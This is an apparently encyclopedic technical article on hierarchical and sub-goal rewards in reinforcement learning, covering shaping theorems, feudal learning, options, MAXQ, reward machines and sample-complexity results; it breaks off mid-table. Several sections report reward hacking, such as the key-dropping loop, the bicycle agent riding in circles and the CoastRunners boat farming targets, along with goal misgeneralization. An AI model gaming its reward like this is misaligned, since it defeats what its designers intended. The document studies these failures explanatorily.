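# Hierarchical reward functions in reinforcement learning and their effect on agent behaviour

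## What a hierarchical reward function is

In reinforcement learning, a hierarchical reward function rewards a learning agent for reaching sub-goals, either in addition to finishing its task or on the way to finishing it. Designers use such functions mainly for long tasks, where an agent rewarded only at the end would almost never receive a reward. Versions of the idea go back at least to the early 1990s. They have had many names since, and the methods differ more than the common label suggests.

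### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot, where it stands and what it holds) and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and a new state. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives each action a probability in every state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the task ends or time runs out.

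The agent does not try to maximise the next reward but the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the hundredth step is worth about 0.37 at the start, so a short route to the goal is worth more than a long one that ends in the same reward.

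The task reward is the reward for what the designer ultimately wants. It is often sparse, meaning zero at nearly every step and positive only on completion. With a sparse reward, the agent has to reach the reward by chance before it can learn anything from it, and then has to work out which of the hundreds of earlier actions deserve the credit. The second difficulty is called the credit assignment problem. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, illustrates it with a researcher looking back on an experiment, who learns more by reviewing the choice of data processing or evaluation metric than by reviewing each keystroke. Researchers are still working on this problem. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) include credit assignment over long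 delays among ten properties they want in a single long-lived agent, and they know of no published evaluation that shows all ten together.

### A courier robot

Suppose a courier robot must pick up a key, use it to open a locked door, and deliver a parcel to a desk on the other side. The designer gives a reward of 1 for the delivery and 0 for everything else. Before training, the robot moves more or less at random. Say it picks up the key in 1 in 20 episodes, opens the door in 1 in 20 of the episodes where it has the key, and delivers the parcel in 1 in 20 of the episodes where the door is open.

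These numbers are illustrative, but the probabilities of completing each stage multiply in the same way in real tasks. The robot receives the delivery reward about once in 8,000 episodes (20 × 20 × 20). In its first 1,000 episodes, it will pick up the key about 50 times and open the door two or three times, and it has about an 88% chance of never delivering a parcel. With five such stages instead of three, it would receive the delivery reward about once in 3.2 million episodes.

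Suppose the robot also gets a reward for fetching the key. It then gets feedback in one episode out of 20, and once it fetches the key reliably, its chance of succeeding at the door is also 1 in 20. If the robot could master each stage from a single success, which no real agent can, it would need about 60 episodes on average instead of 8,000. This is the simplest argument for sub-goal rewards, and it relies on three assumptions, any of which can fail: that the designer has picked the right stages, that something can detect when the robot completes one, and that a robot that is good at every stage is good at the task.

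### Ways of paying for sub-goals

The simplest construction adds bonuses to the task reward. The robot gets 0.1 for picking up the key, 0.1 for opening the door and 1 for the delivery, all in a single reward signal that trains one policy. This is easy to get wrong. If the robot can drop the key and gets the bonus for every pick-up, then picking the key up on every second step forever gives a discounted return of about 5, while making the delivery as intended gives at most 1.2. Collecting the specified reward without doing what the designer intended is called reward hacking. Potential-based shaping prevents this particular case by giving each state a score and adding the discounted change in that score to the task reward. Dropping the key then roughly cancels the reward for picking it up, and the best policy provably stays the same.

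Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), divided the agent instead. A manager chooses a sub-goal, and a worker one level down tries to reach it. In the courier's case, the manager earns the delivery reward, while the worker earns a separate reward for carrying out the manager's latest order. Dayan and Hinton called this principle reward hiding. If the manager orders the worker to a broom cupboard that has nothing to do with the parcel, the worker earns its reward by going there, and earns nothing if it ignores the order and delivers the parcel. This lets the worker become good at reaching places long before the first delivery, while the manager's orders still make no sense.

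The drawback, as Dayan and Hinton acknowledged, is that every worker has to learn every sub-task its manager might set, whether or not the overall task requires it. Their own demonstration shows some of this problem. They divided a 32-by-32 maze into quarters, and those into quarters again. Each block had a manager, which could order a move to a neighbouring block or a search within the current one. The feudal learner wasted many moves that carried out no order, so it started out slower than ordinary Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. It later overtook Q-learning, but Dayan and Hinton had made little effort to tune either learner, so the comparison is only suggestive.

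Later feudal systems differ in how far they hide the task reward from lower levels. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a hierarchy with any number of managers, in which only the top one receives the task reward. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, took what they call a softer approach. Their manager sets a direction in a learned representation of the state, and the worker earns a reward for moving that way but also keeps the task reward. A worker rewarded only for following its manager gains nothing from the task itself, whereas one that also receives the task reward can have reason to disobey a bad order.

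*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced options, which let an agent choose among extended courses of action as if they were single actions. An option has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. One example from the paper, which also suits the courier, is an option for opening a door. Its policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob. It stops when the door is open, and is available only where there is a door. With one option per stage, the courier makes three choices instead of choosing each of a few hundred motor commands.

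That definition doesn't include reward, and a programmer can write an option by hand. But an agent needs some signal of success to learn one, and Sutton and colleagues supplied it by assigning a value to each state in which the option may end. They tested this in a grid of rooms joined by hallways. Each option got a value of 1 for ending in its target hallway and 0 for ending anywhere else outside its room. There was no task, every other reward was zero, and the agent moved at random. Its estimates for the hallway sub-goals still converged on the correct values, so an agent can use sub-goal rewards to learn how to reach a state before any task requires it.

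A pseudo-reward is a reward that only the low level receives, for achieving the sub-goal it was given. Klissarov and colleagues prefer the term "option reward" and stress that it is internal to the agent and separate from the environment's reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) defines a subtask by a termination condition and a pseudo-reward for the state in which the subtask ends. In the door example, the pseudo-reward might be 1 if the subtask ends with the door open and −1 if it ends with the key broken off in the lock. It is used only during learning. Dietterich acknowledges that the programmer has to guess how desirable each ending is, and that the overall solution may be poor even when each subtask is solved as well as possible on its own terms.

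Everything above assumes that the sub-goals are already known, but some methods find them automatically. Klissarov and colleagues describe a family of methods that search for bottlenecks, which are states such as a doorway that the agent must pass through to reach new territory. One early method scores a state by how much more likely it is to lie on successful attempts than on failed ones. On the courier task, this method would first need some successful attempts, and only one attempt in 8,000 succeeds. Klissarov and colleagues describe a common pitfall, which is that finding the hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task directly. The search is worthwhile mainly when the agent can reuse what it finds on many tasks.

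With reward machines, the structure sits in the reward function and not in the agent. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from the remark that somebody has to program the reward function, so there is little reason to hide its inner workings from the learner. A reward machine is a finite-state machine, in effect a chart of stages joined by arrows. The courier's would look like this:

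| Stage | Event that ends it | Next stage | Reward, if the designer pays for sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key yet | Robot picks up the key | Has the key | 0.1 |
| Has the key | Door opens | Door open | 0.1 |
| Door open | Parcel reaches the desk | Finished | 1 |

A detector reports events, each event moves the machine along an arrow, and the reward depends on both the stage and the event. The agent cannot earn the key bonus twice, because the machine has left the stage that gives it. The reward can depend on earlier events as well as the present state, provided a regular expression can describe the relevant pattern of events, which rules out patterns that require unlimited counting. Detector errors put the machine in the wrong stage, a problem that *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses.

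A reward machine does not have to reward sub-goals. In the main example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent fetches coffee and takes it to an office. It receives a reward of 1 if it delivers the coffee without breaking any decorations on the way, and nothing before that. Dividing the task into stages still helps the agent learn. When the agent enters the office without coffee, it receives nothing, but the algorithm can use the machine to work out that the same step would have earned 1 with coffee in hand. The agent therefore starts learning the way to the office before it has ever found the coffee. The designer can also have the machine generate shaping rewards, or train one option for each transition between stages, with a bonus for causing the intended transition and a penalty for causing a different one.

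For language models, the equivalent is a process reward, which scores each step or turn of the model's work, while an outcome reward scores the final result. A model solving a mathematics problem might receive a score for every line of its solution. A language-model agent arranging a delivery through a website might receive part of its reward for finding the order number, part for filling in the form correctly, and the rest for a confirmed booking. Rewards like these, tied to a definite condition, are also called milestone rewards. A program can often check whether a milestone has been reached, much as a sensor can check whether the robot holds the key, but the score for a line of reasoning frequently comes from another model and is therefore an estimate of the step's quality.

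Some authors also use "hierarchical" to mean that objectives are ranked by importance, which has little to do with sub-goals. For example, avoiding people might come first, then delivering the parcel, then saving battery.

### Reward structure and policy structure

Both rewards and policies can be hierarchical or flat. A hierarchical reward refers to sub-goals, while a flat reward depends only on the current state and action. A hierarchical policy has a high level that picks sub-goals or options and a low level that carries them out, while a flat policy chooses single actions directly. Much of the literature conflates these two distinctions, although all four combinations of reward and policy exist.

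| | Flat policy | Hierarchical policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat reward** | Q-learning on the courier task, with 1 for the delivery and 0 otherwise | Option-critic, an algorithm that learns the options and the choice among them from the task reward |
| **Hierarchical reward** | A reward machine that pays at each stage, with a single policy that takes the stage as an extra input | Feudal learning, in which the manager earns the task reward and the worker a reward for obeying |

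The top right cell, which people tend to forget, is the case in which both levels learn from one flat reward. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) names option-critic and a related algorithm, double actor-critic, as examples. Reward machines belong to neither column, since Toro Icarte and colleagues use the same machine to train a single policy in some of their methods and a set of options in another.

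The categories in the table are not always clear-cut. Qian and colleagues call a reward flat if it depends only on state and action, $r(s,a)$. By this definition, simple bonuses for the key and the door are flat too, whatever the designer intended. Their own hierarchical reward has two levels. The low-level function also depends on the current option, so the designer can tell the robot to keep away from the stairs while it carries the parcel to the desk but not while it looks for the key. The high-level function also depends on the previous option, so the designer can ask for a particular order. On the policy side, Klissarov and colleagues argue that hierarchy lies in the learning algorithm, not in the architecture, since a single undivided network can encode options in its weights without any visible part that corresponds to them. You therefore can't always tell which column an agent belongs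 in by inspecting its network.

The distinction matters when someone claims that hierarchy helps. A feudal agent that beats plain Q-learning differs from it in both respects, so the result alone doesn't show which difference caused the improvement. Klissarov and colleagues list three ways hierarchy can improve exploration: it can give the agent targets that are easier to reach than the task itself, make it commit to one behaviour over many steps, and let it search over skills instead of single movements. Only the easier targets are clearly a matter of reward, since an agent could do the other two with only the task reward.

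A bad bonus can make the wrong policy optimal, and a bad set of options can prevent an agent from carrying out the right policy even when the reward is perfect. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, which an agent with one rigid door-opening skill will never produce. In principle, single actions are always enough to express an optimal policy, so the reason to use a hierarchical policy is to help the agent learn in reasonable time.

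The next questions are whether sub-goal rewards speed up learning, whether what the agent learns carries over to new tasks, and what these rewards imply for judging how robust a trained agent is. Answering them takes several kinds of evidence. Theorems can establish, under stated assumptions, when an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but not how quickly an agent finds that policy. Measuring speed requires ablation experiments, which remove one part of a system at a time and so can separate the effect of the reward from that of the policy. Transfer tests check whether learning carries over by giving a trained agent a new task. Comparisons of flat and hierarchical specifications test whether designers get the behaviour they asked for, which an agent may fail to produce even if it learns quickly. Training runs of language-model agents show whether findings from small grid environments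 hold for much larger systems.

Testing robustness requires changed or faulty conditions. One test is to leave the courier's door open, so that the key no longer matters, and see whether the robot still goes for the key. If it does so competently and neglects the parcel, it shows goal misgeneralization, which means that it keeps its skill in the new environment but pursues a different goal from the intended one. Another test is to make the detector report a key that the robot does not hold and see what the robot learns to do in response.

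## What the theorems guarantee about sub-goal rewards

A sub-goal reward fails most obviously when an agent can collect it over and over, as the courier robot can by dropping the key and picking it up again on every second step. If each pick-up earns 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.99, the loop is worth

$$0.2 + 0.2\gamma^2 + 0.2\gamma^4 + \cdots = \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 10,$$

while the delivery itself is worth at most 1. A better learning algorithm only makes the robot more likely to settle on the loop.

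Shrinking the bonus doesn't help much. If the desk is 100 steps beyond the key, the delivery is worth only about 0.37 at pick-up, and the loop still earns more unless the bonus is below about 0.0074. On longer routes, where the robot needs the help, the bonus has to be even smaller.

### Two agents that went round in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half. A bicycle is also very stable on a circle of the right size, so the agent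 could keep this up easily.

The second case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. The agent circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it returned. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

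Randløv and Alstrøm had added the reward for approaching the goal to help the agent learn. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's reward for hitting targets in the same way, as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. But OpenAI reports that it trained the agent on the game's score, which it had assumed would reflect finishing the race. There was no separate reward for finishing that the target rewards could have distorted. This matters because the standard fix protects an existing task reward from the side effects of extra rewards, but cannot supply a missing one.

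### Potential-based shaping

That repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who worked out which extra rewards a designer can safely add. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives, in addition to the task reward,

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

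Ng and his co-authors proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. The proof is short. Add up the extra rewards along any path of $n$ steps, discounting as usual:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the two terms cancel. If the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero as the path goes on. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent's actions have no effect on it. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. With shaping, this becomes

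$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Within a state, every action loses the same amount, so the action that was best before is still best.

For the courier, let $\Phi = 0.2$ while the robot holds the key and $\Phi = 0$ otherwise. Picking up the key earns 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.198. Dropping it gives a reward of −0.2, which counts as −0.198 because it comes one step later, so each lap of the loop adds exactly zero. If the potential is zero once the episode ends, a delivery also earns no net shaping reward, although the robot is rewarded earlier. It gains 0.198 at the pick-up, loses 0.002 for each step on which it carries the key, and loses the remainder, after discounting, at the end.

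The bicycle agent also needs a potential-based reward. If the potential rises as the distance to the goal falls, the agent loses about as much reward by riding away as it gained by riding towards the goal. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards that were not potential-based, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and from sub-goals. Potential-based rewards for targets would not be enough for the boat, because if they were its only rewards, every policy would have the same return and the agent would have no reason to prefer racing to circling. Because potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, a designer who wants new behaviour, such as doing the stages in a particular order, needs a reward that changes it.

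*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a cycle can earn positive shaping reward, so the theorem is overstated when it is summarised, as it sometimes is, as saying that a cycle earns none. Suppose the designer sets the potential to −0.2 while the robot lacks the key and to 0 while it holds the key. A robot that stands still without the key earns 0.002 on every step. Over an unlimited future this adds up to 0.2, the same amount it would have earned by picking up the key at once. Neither choice has an advantage in the long run, but one could look better to a learner that looks only a few steps ahead.

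Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any extra reward on transitions that does not have the potential-based form, there is some environment in which it makes a suboptimal policy look best. Such a reward need not be harmful in every environment. A reward machine that gives the key bonus only once per episode already prevents the loop, but it can still distort the choice of route. Suppose one route reaches the key on step 5 and the desk on step 40, while another reaches the key on step 30 and the desk on step 35. With a one-time bonus of 0.2, the slower route scores about 0.86 and the faster one about 0.85. The robot therefore takes five extra steps on every delivery, because the bonus is discounted less when it reaches the key earlier.

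### What a good potential does

If every potential is safe, the choice of potential affects only how learning proceeds. The ideal potential of a state is the return that an optimal agent would get from it. Substituting this into the formula for $Q'$ gives the best action in every state a value of zero and every worse action a negative value, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. If the designer knew those returns, the agent would have little left to learn. Sub-goal potentials are rough guesses at them. For example, a state in which the robot holds the key is probably worth more than one in which it does not.

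Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning algorithms, a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives only the task reward but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. For a broad class of policies, the two learners also behave identically. The courier's key potential therefore has the same effect as adding 0.2 to the robot's initial value estimates for states in which it holds the key. A good choice of potential speeds up learning, while a bad one, such as a high potential for the broom cupboard, slows it down because the robot has to correct its estimates. Even then, the robot can still learn the right policy.

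### Conditions on the potential

In the proof, the term added when the agent arrives in a state cancels with the term subtracted when it leaves. The agent never leaves the final state of an episode, so $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ stays in the total. The usual solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

Failing to set the potential to zero in final states can undo the guarantee. Suppose an episode also ends when the courier parks in its charging dock, which earns no task reward, and the designer leaves the potential at 0.2 in any final state where the courier holds the key. Parking with the key after 10 steps is then worth about 0.18, while delivering the parcel after 200 steps is worth about 0.16, so the best policy is to pick up the key and park. With a potential of zero in both final states, parking is worth nothing and the best policy is to deliver the parcel. The same leftover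 potential appears if training cuts episodes off at a time limit and the learning algorithm treats the cut-off as a real ending.

The potential may change during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a paper on shaping methods that keep the best policy, credits Devlin and Kudenko with extending the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that depend on time as well as state. The proof still holds because it requires only that the number added when the agent arrives in a state equal the number subtracted when it leaves. A neural network can therefore learn the potential during training, as in some recent work on web-browsing agents. But if a program adds 0.2 when the robot picks up the key and subtracts an updated value of 0.3 on the next step, the robot receives a net penalty of 0.1.

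A potential that depends on the action is riskier because it shifts the value of each action in a state by a different amount. The agent then has to add the potential back and choose the action with the highest $Q'(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)$, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced a method for converting any extra reward into a changing potential of this kind. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can alter the best policy, and proposed shrinking the extra reward to zero during training instead.

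### Good subtasks and poor routes

Potential-based shaping gives a single learner a single combined reward. Once the low level has a pseudo-reward of its own, the two levels maximise different things, and the argument about cancelling terms no longer settles what the whole agent will do. MAXQ, the method of Dietterich, comes with a theory for this case. It splits the value of calling a subtask into two parts:

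$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a).$$

Here $i$ is the current task and $a$ is a subtask it could call in state $s$. $V(a,s)$ is the reward the agent expects while the subtask runs. The completion function $C(i,s,a)$ is the reward it expects from the end of the subtask to the end of the current task.

Dietterich's example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. Every action costs 1, and delivering the passenger earns 20. In one state the taxi is a single move north from the passenger, whose destination is seven moves further on. The top-level task calls "get the passenger", which calls "navigate", which chooses to move north. Going up from the bottom, the move costs 1, finishing the navigation costs nothing more, finishing the "get" subtask costs 1 for the pick-up, and finishing the whole task brings 20 minus 8 for the drive and the drop-off:

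$$-1 + 0 - 1 + 12 = 10.$$

The value of navigating to a place is the same whether the taxi is fetching a passenger or delivering one, so the taxi can learn it once and use it for both. Splitting the values saves memory only when each subtask leaves out information irrelevant to it, such as the passenger's destination while the taxi is still on its way to the pick-up. If every level stores the full state, MAXQ needs 14,000 numbers for the taxi, while an ordinary Q-learning table needs 3,000.

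A subtask can ignore the rest of the task only if it can be solved on its own, and solving subtasks this way can make the overall policy worse. Dietterich distinguishes two standards. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given how the subtasks below it behave. He proved that MAXQ learning converges with probability 1 to a recursively optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action, lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace and breaks ties in a fixed order. That policy may earn much less reward than a hierarchically optimal one.

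A room with two doors shows how. Each step costs 1, and the first subtask is to leave the room.

| | Near door | Far door |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the door | 3 | 5 |
| Steps from the door to the goal | 12 | 4 |
| Steps in total | 15 | 9 |
| Subtask's score with no pseudo-reward | −3 | −5 |
| Subtask's score with pseudo-rewards of −12 and −4 | −15 | −9 |

If a subtask gives no extra reward for the choice of door, the agent leaves by the near one, and the journey takes 15 steps instead of 9. This subtask is solved perfectly, and so is the next, which takes the shortest route from the near door. Giving each door a pseudo-reward equal to the value of the remaining journey fixes this, because the subtask's total is then −15 for the near door and −9 for the far one. Dietterich's own example has the same form, with values of −2 and −6 for the two doors.

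A roughly guessed penalty may work from only some starting points. A penalty of 3 on the near door would be enough from this one, but not from a spot 1 step from the near door and 7 from the far one. From there the robot would still choose the near door and take 13 steps instead of 11. A difference of 8 works from everywhere in the room, but to find it the designer has to know how long the rest of the journey takes. Dietterich describes an earlier method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and improves them by solving the whole hierarchy repeatedly. It reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy. In his own experiments, Dietterich used 0 for endings that counted as success and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for all others. That worked very well on his test problems, but a subtask with two successful endings of different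 quality would still need finer values.

The high level must also exclude pseudo-rewards from its value estimates. If the "leave the room" subtask passed its −12 pseudo-reward up to the parent task, the parent's estimate would include the rest of the journey twice. MAXQ therefore learns two completion functions for each subtask. One includes the pseudo-reward and only guides choices within the subtask. The parent task uses the other, which excludes the pseudo-reward, to estimate the subtask's actual reward.

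These guarantees do not protect against a badly chosen ending for a subtask. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make in his own experiments. Suppose the robot can also walk back from the second room, and the designer defines the second subtask as "reach the goal or leave the room", which mirrors the definition for the first. From most places in the second room, the nearest ending is the door the robot came in by. The robot goes back through that door, returns to the second room under the first subtask, and repeats this forever, although neither subtask contains a bonus to exploit.

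### The cost of finishing a subtask

Even with the right pseudo-rewards, a hierarchical agent can lose time if it must complete each subtask before choosing another. Suppose the courier is heading for one door when it slips and ends up beside the other. It then has to walk back across the room to finish its current subtask. A process in which one decision can last for several time steps is called semi-Markov. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) divides the resulting loss into two parts. One part comes from committing to subtasks when the trained agent acts. The other comes from training the high level under that commitment, because the best choices may differ from those for an agent that can switch subtasks partway through.

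They constructed a grid world in which each step costs 1 and calculated the expected return for all four combinations.

| How the high level was trained | Agent finishes each subtask | Agent chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| To finish each subtask | −12 | −11 |
| To choose again at every step | −14 | −8 |

The usual arrangement (top left) takes 12 steps. Letting the same agent choose again at every step reduces this to 11, and retraining it to choose this way reduces it to 8. If the retrained agent can't choose again at every step, it does worse than the usual one (bottom left).

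Liu and Jing proved that choosing a subtask again at every step is never worse if two conditions hold. First, the high level must already be optimal for the way it was trained to operate. Second, the hierarchy must have only two levels, or the top task must choose directly among all the subtasks available at lower levels. Subtasks can maximise different rewards from the task above them, and in a hierarchy that violates the second condition, choosing again from the top can make the result worse.

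Their experiments used trained agents, which need not be optimal. They trained option-critic agents in a grid of four rooms under two kinds of disturbance. A slip sends the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and a teleport sends it to a random cell anywhere in the grid. When the probability of a disturbance was one third, the average numbers of steps to the goal were as follows.

| Disturbance and number of options | Trained and run to finish each option | Same agents, choosing again at every step | Trained for choosing again at every step |
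|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slips, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Teleports, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Teleports, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

The largest relative improvement, in the first row, is also the least certain. The middle figure of 41.8 has a standard deviation of 35, so a few very poor agents may account for much of it. The results with eight options vary far less and also show an improvement. The agents in the last column still finished each option while gathering experience, and dropped that commitment only when learning from the experience. Agents that chose again at every step from the start of training did worse. Commitment helps an agent explore, but makes it take more steps once it has learned the task.

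The benefit was less consistent in simulated robots. Liu and Jing tested HAC, an algorithm in which upper levels set target states for lower ones. Letting it reconsider its targets at every step raised its success rate from 49% to 72% on a randomised task with a walking robot, but by only two or three percentage points on three other tasks. In a test on a simulated running robot with eight options, the average return rose from 2,111 to 2,268, but the standard deviations were above 600 across 50 runs, so this is weak evidence.

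The four-room results also help separate the effects of the reward from those of the policy. Option-critic learns from the task reward alone, so the steps it loses there come from the structure of the policy and the way the agent uses it, not from a bad sub-goal reward.

### When theory predicts faster learning

The results so far concern what an agent learns in the end. For speed, the most direct results count how much experience an agent needs. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, studied environments that divide into regions, some of which are copies of each other. Their example is a rubbish-collecting robot in a building with many floors and rooms of only a few types. They measured regret, the total reward an agent misses over $T$ episodes compared with the best policy. For a learner that ignores the structure, an earlier bound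 on regret grows as

$$H^{3/2}\,|S|\,\sqrt{|A|\,T},$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $|S|$ the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. For a learner that knows the structure, Wen and colleagues replaced $|S|$ with $M\sqrt{K}$, where $M$ is the size of the largest region and $K$ is the number of different types of region.

For a building with 100 identical rooms of about 25 states each, $|S|$ is about 2,500 and $M\sqrt{K}$ is 25, so using the structure makes the bound 100 times smaller. If all the rooms are different, $M\sqrt{K}$ is 250 and the bound is still 10 times smaller, because the agent knows that a single step cannot take it far. Both expressions are upper limits on regret, so they do not prove that the learner without the structure does worse.

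This improvement comes from knowing in advance where the regions are and which ones match, so that experience in one room counts for all its copies. It doesn't depend on sub-goal rewards, which Wen and colleagues introduce only when they turn to computation. They give each exit of a region a value, much like the pseudo-rewards on the two doors, and compute one option for each set of values. Planning with these options takes less computation when regions are small and exits are few, but it can add regret if the values are poorly chosen. They show that one option per exit is enough to avoid adding regret where the agent can reliably control which exit it takes. For the room with two doors, this means training one subtask for each door and letting the high level choose between them, which avoids having to guess the values −12 and −4.

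Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn to set sub-goals and to reach them at the same time. They asked how many episodes any such learner must need, in the worst case, to get close to the best policy. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the required accuracy, which appear in both expressions, the minimum for a learner without a hierarchy grows as $|S||A|H^2$. For a hierarchical learner it grows as the larger of

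$$|S_l|\,|A_h|\,|A|\,H_l^2 \quad\text{and}\quad |S_h|\,|A_h|\,H_h^2.$$

The subscripts $l$ and $h$ stand for the low and high levels, $A_h$ is the set of sub-goals, and the episode length $H$ is the product of $H_l$ and $H_h$.

In the same 100 rooms, suppose the agent has four moves, each room has four exits, and each 1,000-step episode is split into 20 sub-goals of 50 steps. Without a hierarchy, the expression comes to 10 billion. With one, the low level gives 1 million and the high level 160,000, so the hierarchical minimum is 10,000 times smaller. Much of the difference comes from squaring 50 instead of 1,000. The rest arises because the low level's only input is the agent's position in the current room, so what it learns in one room applies to all of them. If the rooms differ and the low level also needs the room's identity as input, its term rises to 100 million and the advantage falls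 to a factor of 100.

A lower minimum does not guarantee that any particular algorithm reaches it. Robert and colleagues designed a simple hierarchical form of Q-learning and tested it on mazes of rooms and a version of Dietterich's taxi task. In their tests, the bound correctly identified when dividing the task could help. They also cite earlier experiments in which extended actions slowed learning.

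Both papers make strong assumptions about sub-goals. Wen and colleagues give the agent the regions and their types before training. Robert and colleagues assume the available sub-goals are sufficient to solve the task from any state, and measure success against the best policy the hierarchy can express. They acknowledge that this policy may be suboptimal, because their agent cannot abandon a sub-goal halfway. *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, by Drappo, Robert and colleagues, extends this work to sparse rewards and again assumes a known decomposition. None of these bounds includes the experience an agent would need to find the sub-goals itself.

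### Optimal policies and partly trained networks

The shaping theorem compares optimal policies. Proofs that a learner reaches an optimal policy usually require it to try every action in every state infinitely often. A courier robot that uses a camera may never see the same state twice. It relies on a neural network that generalises from the states it has seen, and its designers stop training when the budget runs out.

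Early in training, the robot with the key potential may have picked up the key many times but never delivered a parcel. In that case, the only positive reward it has received is the 0.198 for the key. It may already fetch the key in every episode and then wander about, although delivering the parcel is still the best policy for its reward.

Small errors can also matter more with shaping than the formula $Q' = Q - \Phi$ suggests. Subtracting the potential never changes the ranking of actions when their values are exact, but it can change which errors a network makes when it approximates those values. When the robot is 100 steps from the desk, wasting two steps lowers its return by only about 0.007, while picking up the key changes the potential by 0.2. A network that predicts the large jumps well can still have errors of more than 0.007 when comparing two neighbouring actions, which is enough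 to make the robot choose the wrong one.

The guarantee also applies to each environment separately. If someone leaves the door open, the best policy under the shaped reward is to go straight through without the key. But a network trained only with locked doors has always needed the key to reach the desk, and the proof doesn't cover what it will do when the key is unnecessary.

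## Ablation experiments on what speeds up learning

An ablation experiment on the courier robot could keep the manager and the worker but reward both only for deliveries. Another could keep the bonuses for the key and the door but give them to a single flat policy. If the robot still learns as quickly, the speed did not come from the part that was removed.

Klissarov and colleagues attribute hierarchical agents' faster learning to better exploration, easier credit assignment and the transfer of skills to new tasks. The sample-complexity bounds can't show how much each factor contributes, because they assume good sub-goals from the start.

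### Four tasks for a simulated ant

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) uses ablation experiments to investigate why hierarchical agents had recently begun to solve robot tasks that flat agents could not. A simulated four-legged "ant" robot had four tasks: walking to the end of a U-shaped corridor, pushing a block out of its way to reach a target, pushing a small block to a target, and doing the same in a maze. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting. The hierarchical agents did well, and the flat ones made almost no progress.

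Most of the experiments used HIRO, a two-level agent in the feudal tradition. Every 10 steps, its high level picks a position relative to the robot. Its low level earns a pseudo-reward that grows as the robot gets closer to that position, while the high level learns from the task reward. Nachum and colleagues tested four explanations for the success of such agents:

| | Helps the agent learn from experience | Helps the agent collect useful experience |
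|---|---|---|
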